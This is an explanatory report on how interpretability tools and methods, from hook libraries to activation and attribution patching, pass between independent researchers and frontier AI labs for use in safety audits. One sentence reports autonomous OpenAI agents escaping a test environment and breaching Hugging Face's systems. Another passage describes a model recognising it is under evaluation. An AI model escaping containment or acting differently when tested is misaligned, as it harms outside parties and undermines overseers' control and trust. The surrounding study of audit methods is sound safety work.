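# How interpretability tools pass between independent researchers and frontier AI labs

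## What are interpretability tools, and what would show that outside work influenced a lab?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. An automatic training process sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability tools are methods and software for reading or changing those mechanisms. Universities, nonprofits, startups, independent researchers and teams at frontier labs all build them. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

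Labs have recently begun to rely on these tools for safety work. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work, but now puts more effort into research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so someone reading only the text may miss what went wrong. A white-box audit is a safety examination that uses a model's internals as well as its outputs. Labs publish findings from these audits in system cards, which report their tests of a new model. If outsiders invented the methods behind the audits, then people with no access to the models have helped decide how the companies check them, but it is hard to establish whether they did.

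### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers (OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The list of numbers a layer computes for one token is called an activation. The last step converts the final list into a score for every possible next token.

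How the layers connect is important for everything that follows. A layer does not hand its output straight to the next one. It adds its result to a running sum, the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper, call the stream a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. In symbols, if $x_0$ is the embedding and $f_i$ is what layer $i$ computes, the stream after layer $L$ is

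$$x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + \dots + f_L(x_{L-1}).$$

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can add to it or replace part of it at a middle layer and see how this changes the later layers' output.

Many neurons also share the stream's limited dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons. At that ratio, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1.

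Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, meaning directions in the space of activations that correspond to concepts. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting those directions overlap. This overlap would be one reason why the activation of a single neuron is hard to interpret.

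Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how this could work. Point the features at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results measures how much of that feature the activation contains. This gives 1 for A, −0.5 for B and −0.5 for C. The two −0.5s are interference, which arises because the directions overlap. Networks commonly apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and here gives the correct reading of 1, 0, 0. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the reading after the ReLU is 0.5, 0.5, 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their directions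 cancel to (0, 0), so the activation is the same as if none were present.

So the trick works only if features seldom occur together. If each is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 1% of the cases where any is present, which a network can tolerate.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard trained small networks of this kind in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Each network computes $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a learned correction. They gave one network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were common, it kept only the two most important. When they were rare, it kept more of them by letting their directions overlap. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

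They also wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. This is still partly unclear. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the idea of superposition is true or merely useful, and cite evidence that some models do not store every concept as a direction.

### The families of tool

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reviews most of the current interpretability methods, which fall into roughly six families.

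- Causal intervention, of which activation patching is the main form, replaces an activation from one run of the model with that from another run, to test whether it causes a behaviour.
- Dictionaries of features, above all sparse autoencoders, rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large learned list of directions, in the hope of undoing superposition.
- Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt.
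- Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts one, to change how the model behaves.
- Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true.
- Verbalizers are language models that describe another model's activations in words.

Two groups can use tools from the same family without using the same method. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) calls patching the gold standard for tracing causes, but *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results depend on the choice of prompts, how large a piece of the network the researcher swaps and how the researcher measures the effect. Huang and colleagues describe some verbalizers that need no training, some that learn from questions and answers about the text the model was processing, and some that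 learn by producing descriptions from which a second step can rebuild the activation. If a lab and a university both say "steering" or "verbalizer", that is weak evidence that one learned from the other, so we have to compare their specific procedures.

### Who builds the tools, and what each side has

Interpretability researchers outside the frontier labs seem to outnumber those inside. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, of whom five list Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation, and one of those five did the work before joining Anthropic, according to a footnote. The author list is not a census of the field, and six of the names are staff at Apollo Research, the nonprofit that coordinated the review. The field is also small enough that a few people could change the balance. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimated that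 30 to 60 full-time researchers, inside and outside the labs, work on that strand, which applies simple tools to concrete safety problems.

Every tool in the list requires access to the model's activations, which outsiders often lack. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish three levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and look at the outputs. White-box access includes the weights and activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. A lab has all of this for its own models, while most outsiders have only black-box access to a closed model such as Claude. Outsiders who are granted white-box access typically still don't get the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

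*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that companies resist giving outsiders more access, citing trade secrets and privacy. It describes how little access outsiders got even after a serious incident, in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

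One exception dates from October 2026, when Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, but kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Although Anthropic doesn't employ these six, they work in conditions closer to those of its own staff than to those of a university group, which sees less but can publish its code, data and failures without asking a company.

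Outsiders can still invent methods that are useful for an audit, because they can work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Goyal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, did so for lie detection, training probes on four open models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. Some access to the hidden layers proved crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly. A lab that reads such a paper can apply the method to its closed model the same week, but the outsiders cannot, so they often do not know whether it works on the models that companies sell.

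This route depends on a supply of good open models. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It was written in response to reports that some US officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. Such a ban would presumably harm interpretability startups more than universities.

The gap in computing power between independent researchers and labs matters more for some tools than for others. Probes and steering vectors need little compute. A dictionary of features requires training an extra network for each layer of the model, and Sharkey and colleagues note that this network usually has more parameters than the layer itself. Outside influence may therefore be strongest on the methods that need the least compute, but this is only a guess, because a lab can also take an idea that outsiders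 tried on a small model and build the large version.

### Four grades of influence

If a university group publishes a probe for deception in March, and a lab's system card reports a probe that looks much the same in October, the public record could support any of four explanations of what happened in between.

1. Direct use: the lab runs outside code, data or trained components. The system card might say, for instance, that the lab trained its probe on the university's dataset.
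2. Credited descent: the lab's method cites the outside method and builds on it. Here the lab writes its own code but says that it adapted the March paper.
3. Parallel work: both sides reached the method at about the same time, and neither shows dependence on the other. A talk that the lab gave in February would point this way.
4. No documented link: the probes are alike, but nothing public connects them.

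The same grades apply in the other direction, when a university runs a lab's code or builds on its paper. An outside researcher here means someone who did not work for a frontier developer at the time of the research, whatever job they took later.

Fellowship papers need a separate count because people outside a lab's staff do the research while a lab researcher mentors them. Counting the papers as outside work would credit universities and nonprofits with projects that lab staff helped to shape, and counting them as in-house would hide the lab's need for researchers beyond its own staff.

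Direct use is the easiest grade to prove, because a named dataset or software library is hard to dispute. Credited descent is harder to prove, because a citation can be a courtesy. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) surveyed researchers about the references in their own papers and found that 53.6% of those references had at most a minor influence on their research choices. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence rose with its citation count, from 6.2% at a single citation to 15.6% at 1,000, but was still only 20.6% at 10,000. These are averages over many disciplines, and interpretability may differ. Still, a citation alone is poor evidence of descent, and a sentence in which the lab says what it took from the work is much better.

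A lab's silence about outside work is no more reliable as evidence. *Measuring academic influence* (2015) counts a reference as influential if the citing paper's authors say it was, but concedes that they can be wrong. They may not notice that a paper shaped their thinking, or professional jealousy may keep them from admitting it. A company also has confidentiality as a reason to say nothing. "No documented link" therefore describes only the public record, and a lab may have borrowed an idea without anyone writing it down.

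The fact that outsiders published first doesn't prove much either, because two groups can start from the same older work. Elhage, Hume and colleagues say that superposition was not a new idea, and connect it to the mathematics of compressed sensing and to theories of how groups of neurons encode information in the brain. Anyone who knew that literature could have thought of looking for overlapping features without having read the latest interpretability paper. An earlier publication date shows only that the lab could have borrowed the idea. Stronger evidence would be a sign that the lab knew of the work, or an unusual detail shared by both methods that two groups would be unlikely to choose independently.

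### Would the lab have had the method anyway?

Even when a link between outside work and a lab's method is proven, the grades don't measure whether the lab would have had the method anyway, or how much later. A lab may directly use an outside library every day, but the effect is small if its engineers could have replaced the library in a month. A single cited idea may have a larger effect if it gave the lab a method several years sooner.

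Parallel work is the most informative grade here. If two groups independently reach a method within a few months of each other, each would have had it without the other, with only a short delay.

Outside influence is harder to judge when the method is simple. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran into evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that the best remedy was a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Such a vector is quick to build for anyone who already knows that steering works. Without earlier research, Anthropic would not have known that steering was worth trying, and no document records how long it would have taken to find out. The same post credits people in academia and the safety community with helping the DeepMind team towards its new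 strategy. This acknowledges outside influence on the choice of problems, but it is little evidence of who invented any particular tool.

How long a delay must be to matter depends on what the lab is trying to do. If a team plans 6 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic's now does, a method that arrives a year late could miss the models it was meant for. A one-month delay would probably make little difference unless a release fell within that month.

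## Which open software libraries exist, and do the labs use them?

Nearly every interpretability tool depends on copying or changing a model's activations partway through a run. Open libraries now do this for anyone with an open-weight model, while the labs have their own software for it. A program that uses an open library has to name it in the code, so readers can check for direct use in any code a lab publishes.

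### Hooks

Most of these libraries rely on hooks. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to one part of a model. Whenever that part runs, the hook receives its output before the next part of the model does, and can store a copy, return a changed version, or both. PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for neural networks, has hooks built in.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give a small example with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They prompt it with "The truth is the" and set three neurons in layer 16 to the value 10. The model then reverses the meaning of its output, producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth", for instance. In pseudocode, with a line added to save the original values:

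```
function my_hook(activation):
    saved = copy(activation)                        # keep the original
    activation[last_token, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10  # edit three neurons
    return activation                               # the run continues with the edit

attach my_hook to the neurons of layer 16
output = run model on "The truth is the"
remove my_hook
```

This is easy on one small model, but harder across model families, which name their parts differently, and on large models, which don't fit on one chip. Mistakes are also easy to make. If the researcher forgets the last line, for example, the next experiment runs on an altered model without warning.

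### From Garcon to TransformerLens

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) describes an internal Anthropic tool of the same name for studying models spread over several computers. Researchers elsewhere mostly attached PyTorch hooks to small models in a notebook, and there was no obvious way to do the same with models that large. Garcon runs the model on a server, and the researcher connects to it from a notebook. Each model has named "probe points" where the researcher can attach a function. One process runs on each GPU (the type of chip that does the computing), all the processes carry out each request in step, and one collects the results.

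Garcon saves a lot of time by running the researcher's function where the activations are computed. For example, to find which 10 tokens, out of millions of examples, activate each neuron most strongly, Garcon can keep a running top-10 list at each layer and send back only the list. Sending back every activation would be slower by orders of magnitude, according to Elhage and colleagues. By the time they wrote, Anthropic used Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work.

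Anthropic published a description of Garcon but kept the tool internal. The code was only about 1,000 lines long, but it depended heavily on the company's other software, so it would probably have been of little use to anyone else.

Neel Nanda, the second author of that description, left Anthropic to do independent research, found that open tools for looking inside models were poor, and created the open library TransformerLens in 2022. Its documentation credits Garcon's interface as a heavy inspiration for the core features and acknowledges Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah for building Garcon. The design therefore passed from a lab to an independent researcher. The public description may not have been enough on its own, since Nanda had worked on the Anthropic team that used Garcon. Garcon's rule for what a hook may return came in turn from PyTorch, which is open software.

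In early 2023, Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, introduced Nanda as an independent researcher about to join DeepMind's interpretability team. TransformerLens still counts as work from outside the labs, because Nanda wrote it between the two lab jobs.

### TransformerLens since 2022

For its first few years, TransformerLens rebuilt every model inside a single transformer implementation, so code that a researcher wrote for one model worked on all of them. But adding each new architecture took a lot of work, and any difference from the original could introduce a bug. By default, the library also adjusted the weights on loading, so its activations didn't match those of the original model.

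Version 3.0, from April 2026, dropped this approach. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the new TransformerBridge, which keeps Hugging Face's version of the model and attaches hooks to it under uniform names. A new architecture now needs an adapter, which is far less work than a full rewrite. The release supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from about 200 models in version 2.

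Very few people maintain these libraries. Jonah Larson, a software engineer, took over as primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, when Bryce Meyer stepped back. Meyer had asked for $10,000 for two months of work on the bridge, plus $3,000 for a mentee, on Manifund's crowdfunding page *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*. A total of $30,000 would have paid for him to manage the library through the rest of 2025. By comparison, Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, online in April 2026, lists a salary of $315,000 to $560,000 a year.

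### nnsight, pyvene and SAELens

nnsight, from Northeastern University, works differently. It doesn't run the researcher's edits straight away, but records them as a graph of operations and then merges this "intervention graph" with the model's own computation. Since the graph is only data, the researcher can save it or send it to another computer. An experiment that works on a laptop will run on a distant server with one changed setting.

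The server is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open models loaded for many users at once. According to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, the US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern $9 million for it. Access is free for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. Early testers tried it on Llama 3.1 405B, which is far too big for most university groups to run themselves.

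Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the service because academic research had not kept up with advances in models. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25%. Better open models were already available, so they attributed this partly to engineering difficulties.

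They also compare NDIF with Garcon. They write that Garcon lets users run any code, so sharing it is unsafe and each user needs a separate copy of the model. This doesn't quite fit the description by Elhage and colleagues, who mention several users on one server. Those users could probably share a server because they were colleagues at one company and trusted each other. NDIF accepts only recorded operations and keeps users away from the original weights.

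nnsight keeps each model's own names for its parts, so code written for one model family may fail on another. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) fixes this by adding a thin layer of standard names on top of nnsight, with tests to check them. TransformerBridge, which was already in development, has much the same design, which shows that outside groups can also build similar tools in parallel.

pyvene, by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, comes mainly from Stanford and treats an intervention as a list of settings: which layer, which component, what kind of change. Researchers can upload these settings to Hugging Face so that others can repeat the experiment exactly. Some of its interventions are trainable, so that the software searches for the direction that carries a concept and the researcher doesn't have to supply one. pyvene also handles recurrent networks, which run the same part again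 at every time step. A plain hook would fire at each step, so pyvene counts the steps and acts only at the chosen one. The price of this flexibility is speed, as Wu and colleagues admit.

SAELens, a narrower library from Decode Research, trains, loads and analyses sparse autoencoders, the dictionaries of features described in the previous section. It takes activations from TransformerLens, nnsight or plain PyTorch hooks.

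### How they compare

Speed is not a good reason to choose one library over another for ordinary experiments on one machine. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B with nnsight, pyvene, TransformerLens and an older library called baukit, on a batch of 32 examples. All four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. Loading the model took TransformerLens about 21 seconds and the others between 4.5 and 6, probably because TransformerLens was converting the weights to its own format. Poupart (2025) found in *TDHook* that this conversion also used extra memory and scaled badly with model size. Both tests predate TransformerLens 3.0, which no longer rebuilds the model, so the gap in loading time may well be smaller now.

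The libraries differ much more in speed when a researcher wants thousands of long outputs. Companies that serve models to the public use specialised engines for this, such as the popular open engine vLLM. *vLLM-Lens* (April 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds hooks to vLLM. Its developers generated 1,000 responses with a 30-billion-parameter model while saving one layer's activations. Their plugin was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard software, 10.6 times as fast as the nnsight version that runs on vLLM, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens.

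These figures somewhat overstate the plugin's advantage. Its developers acknowledge that they tuned it on the same computing cluster, and an unreleased version of nnsight matched it on one GPU, though not on four. Its ability to handle very large models is more impressive than the exact ratios. With Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, it tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples in under four and a half minutes, using four machines. But it only reads and edits the residual stream, so anyone studying a single attention head needs another library or has to add the hook.

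| Library | Main strength | Models covered | Very large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Uniform names for every part | About 9,000 | Loading across several devices unfinished in April 2026 |
| nnsight | Experiments that can run elsewhere | Any PyTorch network | Remotely, through NDIF |
| pyvene | Shareable and trainable interventions | PyTorch, including recurrent networks | Can run on top of nnsight |
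| SAELens | Training and loading sparse autoencoders | Any that supplies activations | Depends on the library underneath |
| vLLM-Lens | Speed | Open models that run on vLLM | Up to a trillion parameters, over several machines |

### Traces of use inside the labs

OpenAI is the clearest case of a lab using one of these libraries. Its public code repository shares sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, one of its early open models. The example code imports TransformerLens to extract the activations and switches off one of the library's default weight adjustments. A copy of OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* shows that the import was still there in June 2026. This counts as direct use on the scale in the first section.

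This is a modest example, though, because the code teaches other people how to use a release for a small public model. In the same project OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and the example doesn't show how it read GPT-4's activations. TransformerLens probably saved someone at OpenAI a few days of work, but OpenAI could have managed without it. In March 2024 its Superalignment team released *Transformer Debugger*, a tool for small models that came with OpenAI's own simple software for running GPT-2, including hooks (InfoQ, *OpenAI releases Transformer DB*, 2024).

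SAELens can load Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public set of sparse autoencoders, by name, but this is weak evidence that DeepMind adopted an outside format. SAELens has special loaders for files that other groups made, so its developers may have done all the adapting. They have done some for Anthropic's work, since Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, list an Anthropic design for sparse autoencoders among the additions to SAELens.

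circuit-tracer, the public code Anthropic released to draw attribution graphs, can now run on nnsight, an outside library. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced the release that added this option. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, the first author of the nnsight paper, was among those who worked on it. The option lets circuit-tracer work on many more open models, but it does not affect how Anthropic examines Claude.

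A commenter on the Manifund page found over 500 public repositories that rely on TransformerLens, including some from Meta's research arm and from nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. The commenter didn't mention Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but gave only a few examples, so those labs may use it too.

Lab staff also support and improve these tools. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that Zheng Zhao, lead author of a Meta paper, helped make circuit-tracer work with the transcoders from that paper. Nanda paid for two months of Meyer's work on TransformerBridge and declared a conflict of interest, because several of Nanda's own projects stood to benefit. The declaration doesn't specify whether any of those were DeepMind projects.

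### Why closed models need in-house tools

Public evidence suggests that Anthropic uses in-house software to study Claude. Its April 2026 job advert still lists building Garcon as an example of the work, more than four years after Anthropic first described the tool. Anthropic also mentions a customised system for running models, petabytes of stored activations, and safety audits with deadlines.

Model size used to be reason enough for this. Even in 2026, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* reported that an earlier open tool for reading a model's intermediate predictions ran out of memory on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The trillion-parameter runs with vLLM-Lens suggest that size is no longer the main obstacle.

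Compatibility is still a problem because the open libraries are designed for PyTorch models, usually in the form that Hugging Face distributes, and a lab's best models may not be in that form. Elhage and colleagues wrote that Garcon was closely tied to Anthropic's own model code. The April advert says experience with either PyTorch or JAX, a rival framework from Google, is welcome, and PyTorch hooks don't attach to a JAX model.

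Security is probably the harder problem. A person who can run arbitrary code next to a model's weights may be able to steal them. In an August 2026 job advert, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, Anthropic sought someone to build a "hardened research environment" in which staff can experiment directly on frontier models, and to make sure that access to data follows privacy policy. A lab could bring an open library into such an environment, but would have to check it first and adapt it to the surrounding systems.

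Some outsiders have tried to make open libraries easier to use with closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer nnsight access to closed models while keeping the weights secret, and encourage them to do so. Meyer's funding proposal for TransformerBridge lists research in "closed environments" among its aims. There is no public sign that a frontier lab has taken up either idea for its own closed models.

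For hooks, the grade for Anthropic's work on Claude is "no documented link", and there is little reason to expect a hidden one, because Garcon came before the open libraries. Influence through people is more plausible. ARENA, a popular training course in interpretability, teaches with TransformerLens, so some of the researchers labs hire may already know an interface modelled on Garcon's. They may also keep using TransformerLens for quick tests on small models before they repeat an experiment on a closed one. The code that imports it would then be in a private repository, and a paper about the final result would not need to mention it.

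## How did causal intervention methods pass between universities and labs?

Activation patching, which swaps activations between runs of a model, developed mostly in public. Universities and a nonprofit did most of the work, and their papers usually cite the earlier work they built on, so influence is easier to trace than it is for the software. The main exception is attribution patching, a fast approximation that began inside Anthropic.

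### Activation patching step by step

A good model continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the right continuation is "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" shows which name the model scores as more likely, and by how much.

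1. Clean run: the researcher runs the model on the first sentence and stores its activations. Suppose the logit difference is 3.
2. Corrupted run: the researcher runs it on the second sentence. The difference is now −2, so the model prefers "John".
3. Patched run: the researcher runs the second sentence again, but replaces one activation, such as one attention head's output at the last token, with the stored clean version. The later layers then compute as usual. Suppose the difference is 1.

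The patch has moved the difference from −2 to 1, out of a possible move from −2 to 3:

$$\frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

So this one head recovers 0.6 of the effect. Repeating the third step for every head, layer and token position maps where the model carries the information. A score can fall below 0 if the patch pushes the model the wrong way, or rise above 1 if it overshoots (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

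A fairly high score can also be misleading. A patch that only removed the model's preference, leaving a difference of 0, would score 0.4 in this example without supplying the right name. Nanda warns about this in *Attribution Patching* and recommends checking whether the patch suppressed the wrong answer or produced the right one.

The direction of the patch also matters. Pasting a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient for the behaviour, and pasting a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one will have a large effect, but corrupting one will have none. If the behaviour needs both heads, corrupting one will have a large effect, but restoring one will have none.

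Activation patching has several other names, which makes its history harder to follow. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation.

### From drug trials to language models

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate step. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects their disease, the analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from its effect through the aspirin. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to neural networks, with single neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step. They worked at Harvard, the Technion, Tel Aviv University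 and the Palo Alto Research Center.

Their example was the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change passed through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text but set that neuron to the value it takes for "man". They found that a small part of the network carried much of the effect. They could run the model on the same sentence with and without the change, whereas a patient in a drug trial cannot both take the drug and not take it.

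Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same framework to find where a model recalls facts. They called their version causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the subject's embeddings and then restored one clean activation at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. They then developed ROME, which edits the weights of one middle layer to change a fact.

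Meng and colleagues, who worked at MIT, Northeastern and the Technion, credit Vig and colleagues for the approach. Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers. No frontier lab was involved at this stage.

### Finding whole circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out one task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the John and Mary example, a task called indirect object identification. All five researchers worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and one was also at UC Berkeley. The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

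They introduced path patching, which changes what one component sends to another but leaves its other connections alone. Starting from the output, they looked for the heads that affected it directly, then for the heads that affected those, and so on back through the network. They found 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, some stop later heads from attending to it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit failed the hardest of their tests, so the explanation is incomplete.

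Wang and colleagues describe path patching as a generalisation of the method Vig and colleagues used. They worked at Redwood, a nonprofit, and also credit Anthropic's 2021 paper on transformer circuits for their notation and for the concept of induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Such credits are easy to lose track of. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 attributes Redwood's circuit to Anthropic.

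In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. Conmy was independent, and the others were at University College London, Cambridge and the nonprofit FAR AI. Part of the work was done at Redwood. ACDC works backwards from the output through every connection in the model, replacing what each one carries with the corrupted version. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection.

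One test of ACDC used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But it needs a new search for every behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead trained an agent to remove connections, using twelve behaviours. The agent then found circuits for behaviours it had not seen, without a new search.

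### Attribution patching and its failures

Ordinary patching requires a separate run for each activation. The Google DeepMind paper *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, DeepMind's closed model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates the effects of patching all of them from three passes through the model.

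Let $f(a)$ be the logit difference when one activation has the value $a$ and everything else starts from the corrupted sentence. Patching measures $f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corrupted}})$. Over a short distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so the change is roughly the distance moved times the slope at the starting point:

$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

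Here $\nabla f$ gives the slope for each number in the activation. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, computes these slopes for every activation in a single backward pass. The researcher therefore needs one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass. Each estimate then takes only multiplication and addition. Nanda calculates that this method would make testing every head at every position in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster on a 100-token prompt.

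The approximation is poor when a patch changes a lot at once. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it worked well for single attention heads but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer.

It can also fail on single heads, because attention weights barely change with the score when they are near 0 or 1. For example, if the patch lowers the score behind a weight from 8 to −2, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. The slope at 8 is about 0.0003, so multiplying it by the score change of −10 gives an estimate of about −0.003, and an important head looks irrelevant.

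The estimate also fails when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If the two effects are 10 and −9.5, the true total is 0.5. A 5% error that turns the second into −9.975 shrinks the estimate to 0.025.

Kramár and colleagues correct for both problems in AtP\*. It recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line approximation only for what comes after them. It also repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time, so that the effects no longer cancel in some of the passes. They recommend then running ordinary patching on the highest-ranked components to remove false alarms. This doesn't find important components that were ranked too low, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

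### How attribution patching reached DeepMind

Nanda started working on attribution patching at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume, who were on the team there. Nanda finished the work independently after leaving and published it, in 2022 according to Kramár and colleagues, then advised on the AtP\* paper while at DeepMind. The idea thus moved from one lab to another with Nanda, although DeepMind credits the independent publication.

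DeepMind might also have found the formula elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues cite work from 2016 onwards that used similar estimates to decide which parts of a network to delete.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the same idea to the connections between components. On average, this recovered known circuits better than ACDC and the other existing methods. Syed was at the University of Maryland, and Rager and Conmy were independent. Kramár and colleagues call the paper concurrent work, but they follow it in dropping the minus signs before averaging over prompts, so that positive and negative effects don't cancel.

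The basic design of DeepMind's experiments is better evidence of outside influence. Kramár and colleagues write that they follow two Redwood projects from 2022 in pasting corrupted activations into the clean run, and they cite Vig, Meng and the Stanford group described below for activation patching. They specify what they took, so the credit is more than a courtesy.

DeepMind had already used patching on a closed model. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied how Chinchilla picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions and found that patching, which the paper calls an existing technique, worked on a model that large. The paper identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs behind the answer, but its explanation of how the heads work held only partly when the answer labels were random. Meng and colleagues had published causal tracing less than a year and a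 half earlier.

### When does a network implement an algorithm?

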